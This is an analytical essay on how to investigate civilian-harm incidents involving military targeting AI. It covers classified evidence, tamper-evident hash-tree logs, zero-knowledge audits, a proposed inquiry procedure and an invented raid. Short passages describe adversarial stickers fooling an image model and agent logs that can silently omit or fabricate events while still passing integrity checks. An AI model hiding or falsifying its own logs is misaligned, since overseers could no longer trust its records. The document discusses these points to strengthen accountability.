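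The defence could not make the same check. It asked to question an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Wolffenbuttel's *MH-17 Trial* (2021), and the prosecutors told the judges to take the gaps in their colleague's access into account. By June 2021 the investigating judge had again asked the United States to release or disclose the images, under conditions if necessary, according to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day, 7 June 2021* (2021). The prosecution service reports that it obtained no images from the United States.

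Wolffenbuttel argued that evidence of this kind should be used only to find evidence that everyone can test. He had been an apprentice at the law firm that defended one of the accused, but the rules of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated confidential intelligence similarly. The MH17 judges did not need the American statement. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) lists their evidence that the missile came from a field near Pervomaiskyi, which is also south of Snizhne. The evidence included photographs of the smoke trail, an eyewitness's account, intercepted calls, images of the field before and after the launch, and missile fragments. Defence lawyers had been able to question the eyewitness, with restrictions to protect him.

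The public evidence therefore gives people a reason to trust the American statement as well. The prosecutor's word alone would have been a weaker reason, because he had a stake in a conviction and the Americans chose what to show him. The CTIVD, which examined the Dutch services' files for the safety board, had no such stake. An investigation of a strike involving AI would depend more on a reviewer like the CTIVD, because nobody outside an operations room can photograph what Maven showed its users the way people photographed the smoke trail over Snizhne.

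### Delay, and who decides

Some findings can wait until an informant has moved away or a camera has gone out of service. But officials can also use delay to avoid embarrassment, as the reported plan to hold the Minab report until after the midterms suggests. A report could include the facts that need no delay, such as whose missile it was, and give a date or event for releasing each withheld passage. Officials would then have to justify each extension.

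Somebody other than the agency that made the mistake also has to settle disputes about what must stay secret. In France, when a judge asks a minister to declassify a document, the minister must consult an independent commission on defence secrets but may ignore its advice. The United States created an appeals panel in 1995, with members from several departments and the National Archives. It has ordered the release of more text in most of the documents it has ruled on. But many requests have waited years for a decision, most of the panel's members represent agencies with secrets of their own, and an agency head can appeal its decisions to the president.

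A president could also abolish the panel by issuing a new executive order. Presidents have set American secrecy policy by executive order since Truman in 1951, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004). A panel set up by statute would be harder to remove. Its members would need the right to overrule the originator, or at least to disclose publicly that the originator refused.

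### The mosaic argument

Officials sometimes accept that a detail is harmless on its own and still refuse to publish it, because an enemy could combine it with others. Courts and lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Such combinations can be revealing. In January 2018 people noticed that a fitness app's public map of its users' runs showed the outlines of military bases in Afghanistan and Syria, although no single run was a secret. Similarly, if twenty strike reports each gave the minute a satellite took a picture, an enemy could work out when the satellite passed over and hide its launchers at those times.

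Senior Circuit Judge Williams described an "Operation Mosaic" in which the FBI tested on itself what seemingly innocuous details released under the Freedom of Information Act could reveal. The bureau's director wrote about the test in 1982.

*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the general truth that harmless details can reveal secrets when combined from the abuse of that truth to justify withholding a particular document. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government refused to name hundreds of people it had detained, arguing that a full list would show terrorist groups how the investigation was going. In 2003 a federal appeals court accepted the argument by two votes to one. The families of innocent detainees had a strong interest in those names, and the dissenting judge thought the court had deferred too readily to the government.

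Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005; abstract at Resource Connection) called the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could falsify. An official can always say that some unknown enemy might hold the missing piece. Pozen wanted courts to examine such claims more closely.

In a dispute over an incident involving AI, a reviewer could ask the agency to identify the other pieces of information and explain what an enemy would learn from all the pieces together. The agency could answer in secret. The reviewer could then repeat the FBI's exercise by giving the draft report and everything already public to analysts who don't know the source, and asking them to identify the source. If they fail, the agency's claim is weaker, although the enemy may know things that the analysts don't.

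### A fingerprint on day one

Even a well-written summary is unreliable if someone altered the records before the author read them. A state can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to a record, which makes later changes detectable without revealing the record's contents.

A hash function turns any file into a short code, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint or to make a second file that matches. Every evening, a military could publish the fingerprint of that day's targeting records, before anyone knew which strike had gone wrong. If an investigator later received altered records, their fingerprint would not match the published one.

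One published fingerprint can cover a whole set of records. In a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the computer joins fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, remains. In a toy example with eight records and two-digit fingerprints, the computer joins each pair by multiplying the left fingerprint by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The first pair, 12 and 45, gives 36 + 315 = 351, so the joint fingerprint is 51.

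| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 83, 20, 67, 31, 58, 94 |
| Pairs | 51, 89, 18, 32 |
| Fours | 76, 78 |
| Root, published on day one | 74 |

Two years later, a court wants to see record 6. The military hands over that record and three fingerprints: 67 (record 5), 32 (records 7 and 8 together) and 76 (records 1 to 4 together). The court's expert then does the following.

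1. She computes the fingerprint of record 6 and gets 31.
2. She joins 67 and 31: 201 + 217 = 418, so 18.
3. She joins 18 and 32: 54 + 224 = 278, so 78.
4. She joins 76 and 78: 228 + 546 = 774, so 74, which matches the published root.

If somebody had changed "clinic" to "depot" in record 6, its fingerprint might have become 35. The same steps would give 46, 62 and finally 62 instead of 74. The expert learns only three meaningless numbers about the other seven records.

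Someone could easily cheat a system of two-digit fingerprints by trying different wordings until one matched. Real systems typically use fingerprints with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. They should also add a long random number to each record before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise an enemy who suspected that a record contained only a name and the word "approved" could compute the fingerprint for every likely name paired with that word and look for a match.

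The number of extra fingerprints grows by one each time the number of records doubles, so opening one record out of 5,000 takes thirteen extra fingerprints. The public logs that protect billions of website certificates use this method, according to *Right to History* (2026). *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The system publishes roots on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 recorded events. It encrypts each record with its own key, so an auditor who needs three records can open only those. But if a court compels the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, whoever receives it can open every record in the batch.

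Someone outside the organisation must keep a copy of the latest fingerprint of its log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents, notes that a privileged insider could rewrite the whole log, and that only a comparison with an outside copy of the fingerprint would reveal this. The system also lets an operator erase the contents of old records without invalidating the chain of fingerprints. This protects private data, but a military could use the same feature to destroy evidence.

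### What a fingerprint cannot prove

A matching fingerprint does not show that the record is true. If the Pentagon had published a fingerprint of its target database the day before the Minab strike, the fingerprint would have proved only that the database listed the school as a military facility. That would still help an investigator because nobody could correct the entry afterwards and claim that the planners had ignored the correct information.

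It also does not show that the records are complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee that every event reaches it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a logical proof that if the people under investigation write the only log, they can leave out an event and the log will look exactly as if the event had never happened. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's log. Checking the chain of fingerprints revealed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software revealed all 28.

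Records can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records were lost when several programs wrote to one log at the same time. With two programs, 9.66% of the records silently disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. A military operations centre has many programs writing at once, so its engineers would need to design against such losses.

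The remedy is a second record that the targeting staff do not control, such as the missile units' launch records. But launch records would not capture a near miss, because no missile was launched.

Zhao also suggests how to report the results honestly. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor writes down the exact claim, the period it covers, which records would settle it and who wrote those records. Suppose the claim is that an officer opened the latest image before every strike in March. If the log of opened images is complete, one strike without an opened image contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence covering every strike. If a server failure destroyed an hour of the log, the claim may be impossible to settle, and the auditor should name the missing record instead of announcing a violation.

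A military could publish a root and still keep every record closed for decades, or open only the records that suit it. Investigators must therefore be able to choose which records to open, and to demand the neighbouring ones.

### Proving a fact without showing the record

Researchers are developing a more ambitious method that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for using such proofs to audit AI systems. In principle, a military could prove that the model it had committed to, given the committed data, put a particular building on the target list, without revealing the model or the data.

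The main obstacle has been the computing time needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes 803 seconds on a single graphics processor to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens correctly. Checking a proof takes from milliseconds to a few seconds. An investigator could spend 13 minutes on each prompt, though a chatbot company hardly could. At that speed, proving all 200 runs of a replay test would take about 45 hours. Proof systems are also quickly getting faster. The paper lists a commercial system, Attestable, that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second.

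Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate steps of a model's calculation in a hash tree and opens a few at random. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the assurance is statistical. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary user, sends random queries and only then asks the company to prove its answers. An inspector could adapt this by secretly adding test targets to a day's work. Alternatively, a secure chip can sign a statement of which program ran, but the public then has to trust the chip's maker.

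These methods are not ready to settle a dispute about a strike. Most of the research concerns a single model, whereas a targeting system combines several models with databases and human decisions. Current provers also convert the model to simpler arithmetic, so an investigator would have to check that the converted version behaves like the model in service. Proofs about logs are less advanced. A military might want to prove that a committed log contains an officer's approval without showing the entry, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that kind of proof to future work. A proof about a log could also mislead if entries were false or missing.

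### Would publishing a failure help the enemy?

A military may object that explaining how its AI failed would teach an enemy to deceive it. Enemies adapt to what they learn. Wolffenbuttel writes that armed groups in the former Yugoslavia shot down Predator drones from helicopters once they knew the drones were watching them, and that Bosnian Serb forces waited for clouds to hide them from satellites. How much an enemy could gain from a report depends on the kind of failure it describes.

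Outdated records are among the safest failures to disclose. An enemy who learns that some entries in a target database are ten years old still does not know which ones. In the Minab case, US government auditors had already publicly reported deficiencies in the database in 2020, so the Pentagon would reveal little by confirming that an old record caused the strike.

Errors in recognising objects, such as a model's confusion of drilling rigs with rocket launchers, are riskier to publish because they invite decoys and disguises. But an enemy can often see the mistake already, because the burnt-out rig is on its territory. The report would confirm the mistake and might also reveal the angle, light and distance at which the model fails, which are the details an enemy would need. In 2018 the computer scientist Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, who had full access to a model, designed black and white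 stickers that made it misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in about 85 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car. A public report could therefore name the type of object the model confused and leave the exact conditions to the secret version.

Enemies can also exploit published details of safeguards. Since Minab, CENTCOM has given analysts more open-source information about civilian activity near targets. If a report listed the websites the software searches, an enemy could invent a school online to protect a barracks. If a cleared reviewer tests whether the software finds real schools, the report need only tell the public that it now looks for signs of civilian use.

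Secrecy can also cause harm. Allies who use the same software may repeat the mistake, while drillers who knew of the danger could mark their rigs or report their positions. Secrecy protects less when the weak component is a general-purpose language model that the enemy can buy and test.

Computer-security researchers face a similar problem when they find a flaw in widely used software. They usually tell the maker privately, often allow about 90 days for a repair, and then publish. A military could follow the same sequence, and investigators could replay the original inputs on the repaired version before the details are published. Some weaknesses can't be repaired, such as a camera's inability to tell children from goats at a given height. The military could then reasonably keep the height secret, but it should have to show the reviewer that its crews no longer rely on that camera to decide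 who is in a house.

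## What would a credible arrangement look like, and what would block it?

Twin reports and fingerprints help only if an independent investigator has seen the evidence and can publish the findings. No existing kind of inquiry guarantees all of that, so a credible arrangement would have to combine parts of several.

### How the five models compare

The table rates each model against the six tests. The ratings are judgements based on a handful of cases, and choosing different cases would change some of them.

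| Test | Military review | Inspector general | Safety board | UN mission | Public inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak: the responsible commander can approve or reject the findings. | Medium: the president can remove the Pentagon's inspector general. | Medium: Annex 13 shields investigators from orders, but Iran led the inquiry into Flight 752. | Strong: the same three experts accused both Iran and the US. | Strong: Owen pressed for an inquiry that the home secretary had refused. |
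| Access | Strong: the Kunduz hospital team could read the gunship's data. | Medium: Brereton compelled soldiers to answer, but Hegseth withheld his phone. | Weak if a state resists: Moscow hid Flight 007's recorders for nine years. | Weak: Washington did not answer the mission's requests. | Medium: a judge can compel the home government but not an ally. |
| Technical competence | Unproven: nobody has reported a replay of Maven on the Minab data. | Unproven: no overseer is publicly known to have rerun a disputed model. | Strong: the NTSB traced how Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. | Medium: it identified the missiles but had no software to test. | Unproven: the Afghanistan inquiry has ballistics experts, but no inquiry has tested a targeting AI. |
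| Promptness | Varies: Israel took four days over World Central Kitchen, and the Pentagon has published nothing on Minab. | Weak: the Signal report took eight months and Brereton's four years. | Medium: the MH17 report took fifteen months. | Medium: the mission reported on Minab in about seven months. | Weak: the Hawija report came almost ten years after the bombing. |
| Publicity | Weak: the Pentagon gave each deadly Yemen strike one paragraph. | Medium: readers could check the main reasoning of the Signal report. | Medium: the MH17 report was public, but the US military keeps its safety boards' analysis secret. | Strong: lawyers could read and criticise the mission's reasoning. | Medium: Owen held 34 open days but kept some evidence closed. |
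| Consequences | Medium: sixteen people received punishments over the Kunduz hospital, and nobody did over Kabul. | Weak: the Pentagon refused to plan its compliance with the civilian-harm laws. | Medium: ICAO changed its interception rules after Flight 007. | Weak: a mission can only report and recommend. | Medium: New Zealand created an Inspector-General of Defence after Burnham. |

Military reviewers can read almost everything, but they answer to the commander. A UN mission is independent of any commander but can read almost nothing. Adding up the ratings would be misleading because one failure can cancel several strengths. For example, the UN mission was independent and published its reasoning, but it could not explain why the Minab school was on the target list.

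Technical competence is the hardest quality to borrow from existing institutions. Only the safety boards have shown that they can analyze how a machine made a decision, and they did it with a civilian car whose maker cooperated. A military would have to develop that skill.

### A procedure in nine steps

The following procedure is a proposal assembled from the five models.

1. An inquiry opens automatically when there is credible information that an operation killed, injured or wrongly detained a civilian. No commander can decline to open it. Its first task is to find out whether an AI system supplied, ranked, filtered or acted on any of the information behind the operation. Units must also report near misses.
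2. Within six hours, the service freezes the AI records, including the software version, settings, inputs, screens and click logs. The supplier stops updating or deleting the version in use.
3. Within three days, an investigator from outside the chain of command takes charge. The legislature has approved a standing list of such people, who serve fixed terms and can compel testimony and documents.
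4. A technical team with security clearance replays the decision. Every supplier has already agreed by contract to provide its model and engineers.
5. Safety investigators interview staff in confidence. Separate investigators look for crimes and breaches of discipline, using the logs and sworn testimony, and cannot see the confidential interviews.
6. By day 30, the lead investigator publishes an interim statement. It covers whose forces were responsible, how many people they harmed, whether AI was involved, what is still unknown, and the date of the next statement.
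7. Within twelve months, the investigator finishes a secret report and a public one, and a cleared reviewer certifies that they are equally certain. The investigator publishes the public version on a fixed date, with any disputed passages blacked out.
8. An independent panel rules on each disputed passage within 60 days. If an ally has vetoed a passage, the panel discloses that a veto exists.
9. Within 90 days of publication, the ministry publishes a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejects.

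The limits of twelve months and 90 days come from Annex 13. The other limits are choices, though not unrealistic ones. American analysts took a week to conclude that US forces had probably hit the Minab school, so a month is long enough to make that conclusion public.

The automatic trigger would change current practice most, because an American commander can now decide, after a short assessment by his own staff, that a case needs no investigation. The fixed publication date in step 7 would matter almost as much. A ministry that disputed a passage could no longer delay the rest of the report.

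### An invented raid

Suppose the intelligence service of a state called Arden has a recording of a bomb-maker's voice, which an ally intercepted. Arden's software compares the recording with the voices of two million callers and proposes a match with a veterinarian in Velia, a friendly neighbouring state. The match scores 91 out of 100. Arden's commandos cross the border without telling Velia.

| Date | What happens |
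|---|---|
| 9 March 2027 | At 02.40 the commandos storm a farmhouse, shoot the vet's brother dead and take the vet away. Velia protests at 08.00, which triggers the inquiry. By 14.00 the service has frozen its records. |
| 12 March | A retired judge from the standing list takes charge. Velia sends an observer and its police evidence. |
| 14 March | Arden frees the vet, whose fingerprints do not match the bomb-maker's. |
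| 8 April | The judge's interim statement confirms that Arden's forces killed an innocent man and that software had proposed the target. |
| May to July | The technical team repeats the search and tests how officers read the result. |
| 9 December | The judge publishes the public report, with three passages blacked out. |
| 7 February 2028 | The panel restores one of the three. |
| 8 March | Arden's government replies to the recommendations. |

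The technical team finds the main cause by simple arithmetic. In the supplier's own tests, the software wrongly matched about one voice in 100,000, so a search of two million callers should produce about 20 false matches. Even if the bomb-maker was one of the callers and the software found him, he would be one of about 21 names, and a name picked at random from that list would have just under a 5% chance of being his. The vet had the highest score, which made him more likely than that to be the bomb-maker, but nobody had measured how much more likely.

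When the team reruns the search on the frozen copy, 21 callers pass the threshold. The planners had seen only the vet's name and the number 91, which they mistook for a 91% probability. The team then gives the file to 40 officers from another command. Fifteen of the 20 who see only the vet's name and score recommend a raid, compared with two of the 20 who also see that there were 20 other matches.

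An analyst tells the safety investigators in confidence that everyone on her shift reads the score as a probability. The judge can publish that finding without naming her. Meanwhile, the military police learn from the click log that the duty officer did not open the photographs before certifying the second identification that Arden's rules required. They can charge him without using anything the analyst said.

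Arden's service wants to withhold the ally's role, the size of the voice database and the number of matches. The panel lets it keep the first two secret but orders it to publish the number of matches, because the 21 matches explain the mistake and reveal very little to an enemy. The ally never lets the judge hear the original recording, so the report lists one unanswered question, whether the voice was the bomb-maker's at all.

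Arden agrees to display the number of other matches beside every score. It rejects a recommendation to consult Velia before any future raid, because it fears leaks. Knowing this, Velia can decide whether to keep sharing intelligence. The victims of most wrongful strikes have no government with that much influence over the state that attacked them.

### Governments, allies and suppliers that refuse

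Arden's government obeyed its own law in this example. A less willing government could appoint a loyal investigator, ignore a demand for documents or tell the investigator not to publish. The Pentagon's handling of the Minab report shows how easily officials can delay a finished investigation when they control its release. A legal deadline for publication and an investigator's own right to publish would make such a delay unlawful, but someone would still have to enforce the law.

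Legislators can do that with money. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a clause that would limit Hegseth's travel spending to 25% of its normal level until the committee received the investigations of Minab and three strikes on Yemen (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). The clause affects the person responsible for the delay, but he could satisfy it by giving the committee a report that stays secret. A law passed in December 2025 had already withheld a quarter of the travel budget until he delivered unedited video of American strikes on suspected drug boats. The new clause also requires that video, which suggests that the smaller penalty did not work.

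From January a Democratic committee chair could also issue a subpoena, but an administration can resist one for years. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. As a last resort, a member of Congress who has read a secret report can disclose it in a legislative session without risking prosecution, because the Constitution protects what members say there. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to put the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on the public record. The protection does not help if the Pentagon never gives Congress the report.

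No national law can override an ally's veto over evidence that the ally holds, but the state that acted can still explain its own decision. In the invented raid, Arden's servers held the threshold, the 21 matches and the misleading screen, and lacked only the origin of the recording. If a state acted on only a score from an ally, the investigator can publish that the state used force on information it could not check. That finding would embarrass the government more than a vague reference to a partner's intelligence, and might persuade it to demand better terms from the ally.

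A supplier that refuses to cooperate is easier to deal with if the government acts before it signs the contract. The US could make its contractors' protection against product liability conditional on help with investigations. A company that withheld its model would then have to defend itself in court like any other manufacturer. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Congress could add a duty to cooperate to that requirement, and the Pentagon could refuse to approve a model unless the company had deposited a copy for investigators. Governments that depend on a single supplier would find it harder to insist on such terms.

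### Too many strikes, and fear of the inquiry

American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, an average of 425 a day, according to a figure from the monitoring group Airwars cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). No country has enough engineers with security clearance to replay each disputed case at that rate, and an automatic trigger that produced hundreds of unfinished inquiries would discredit the procedure.

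Investigators could give every credible report of harm a short answer, saying whose strike it was and whether AI was involved, and keep the full procedure for the deadliest cases and a random sample of all strikes. The sample can be small. Suppose staff dismissed a warning about old data in 1% of CENTCOM's 13,600 strikes. If investigators checked the logs of 300 strikes chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one such case, even if nobody had complained. Sampling would help them find faults in the system, but most bereaved families would still get only the short answer.

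Some officials fear that inquiries would discourage soldiers from using software that saves lives. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported, and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The fear has some basis, because if only AI-assisted strikes triggered an inquiry, a cautious commander might go back to paper lists, even where the software was better at noticing a clinic. Step 1 therefore depends on the harm, whether or not people used AI to plan the strike. A commander could still avoid questions by keeping no record of what the software did, so the investigator has to treat a missing log as a failure in itself.

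Inquiries could also help good software win acceptance. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and 30% of the time in snow, while human analysts were right 84% of the time. Today's version is probably far better, but the public has no comparable figures for it. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, the system made no more errors than trained human operators. The Pentagon would struggle to show that without reliable records of both the system's errors and the operators'.

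### What Congress is considering

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and parts of them went into the Senate's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The House wrote its own clauses.

| Proposal | What it would require | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Senate section 1647 | A repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI | Similar failures in different commands would become visible |
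| Senate section 1653 | Regulations that keep a clear, accountable human chain of command over the use of force | It would be clearer who had to approve a strike |
| House section 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Staff would have a route for reporting near misses |
| House section 1524 | A revised directive covering AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on force, with rules on "auditability, traceability, and accountability" | Logs would exist |
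| Bill by Senator Mark Kelly | Retention of records about targeting decisions | Logs would survive |

The repository would cover near misses as well as failures, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would supply part of step 1. The House's extension of the directive to target selection matters more for a case like Minab, where people decided on targets that software had proposed. An analyst at the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

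These clauses would leave better evidence, but they would not require anyone to use it. Just Security found that none of the six Senate bills covers reviews or investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. It also found that few of the proposals require reports of civilian harm, as opposed to technical failures, and that they give little guidance on which records an investigator would need to reconstruct a decision. A repository based on these proposals might record that a sensor failed in fog but have no entry for Minab, where the software may have worked as designed on a false record. A simple fix would be to add civilian harm to the list of reportable incidents and require the service to freeze its records after each one.

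Negotiators from both chambers have to merge the two versions and could drop any of these clauses. Congress usually votes on the result in December or January. If the clauses are dropped, the Congress that sits from January 2027 can try again. The day after the midterms, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, set out his plans in *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026). He wants to re-establish a subcommittee for oversight and investigations, have senior Pentagon officials testify in public more often, and examine contracts with private companies. He said the war with Iran is "top of mind". He mentioned neither Minab nor AI, but both would fit within those plans.

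The day before the election, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) argued in *Questions for Congress* that lawmakers should question the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections against civilian harm. The most urgent question in the Minab case is whether anyone kept a copy of Maven as it was on 28 February. A general could answer yes or no without revealing a secret.

### Paying the victims of lawful accidents

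Even an excellent investigation can leave a family without a remedy. Crootof explains that criminal liability for acts in war requires someone to have acted wilfully, and that a state owes reparations only for a wrongful act. She considers both thresholds appropriate, but an honest mistake can fall below both, and victims then have no remedy under international or American law.

Crootof has long argued for filling this gap with compensation. In a 2022 law-review article, *War Torts*, she proposed an international system under which states would pay for civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the act was lawful, much as a driver can owe damages for a crash without having committed an offence. The system would work alongside the prosecution of war crimes. She expects payments to give victims formal recognition and to give armed forces an incentive to take more care, which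 careless leaders would find harder to undermine.

The idea suits AI-involved incidents particularly well, because responsibility is often spread across an analyst, a database, a supplier and an officer, and no one may have committed a crime. A family would have to show only that the state's forces harmed them. The officers involved would also have less reason to hide what the screen showed, since the payment would not depend on their guilt.

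The financial incentive would probably be modest. If the US had paid 100,000 dollars for each of the 153 civilians it admits killing in Yemen in 2025, the total would have been 15.3 million dollars, roughly the price of seven or eight Tomahawk missiles. A rich state might treat this as a cost of war. The paperwork might matter more, because with each payment the US would acknowledge a death that the Pentagon might otherwise never have counted. Disputes over who was a civilian would remain, as the general's count at Baghuz showed, and a state could reduce its bill by classifying more of the dead as fighters.

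States are unlikely to accept such an obligation soon. The US already has a voluntary scheme that lets commanders make payments without admitting liability. Congress made 3 million dollars available for it in 2020, but the Pentagon made no payments under it that year. A first step would be to require an offer of payment within a fixed time of any confirmed civilian death. In the invented raid, Arden could have paid the vet's family in April, as soon as the interim statement confirmed that his brother was innocent, without waiting for the military police.

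### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International rules could in principle bind states that would never pass such laws themselves. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, they considered what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future agreement.

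The conference ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

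The parties' clearest agreed wording on accountability is in eleven guiding principles from 2019, which state that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. None of the principles requires a state to keep logs or investigate deaths. The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so even a strong treaty might not cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets to people.

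States have agreed to stronger wording on traceability outside the UN. In a political declaration that the US launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, governments pledge to build military AI with data sources, methods and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. The declaration is not binding and contains no commitments to outside investigators. A short addition committing states to preserve those records after any civilian death, and to open them to someone outside the chain of command, would give an investigator most of what steps 2 and 3 require.
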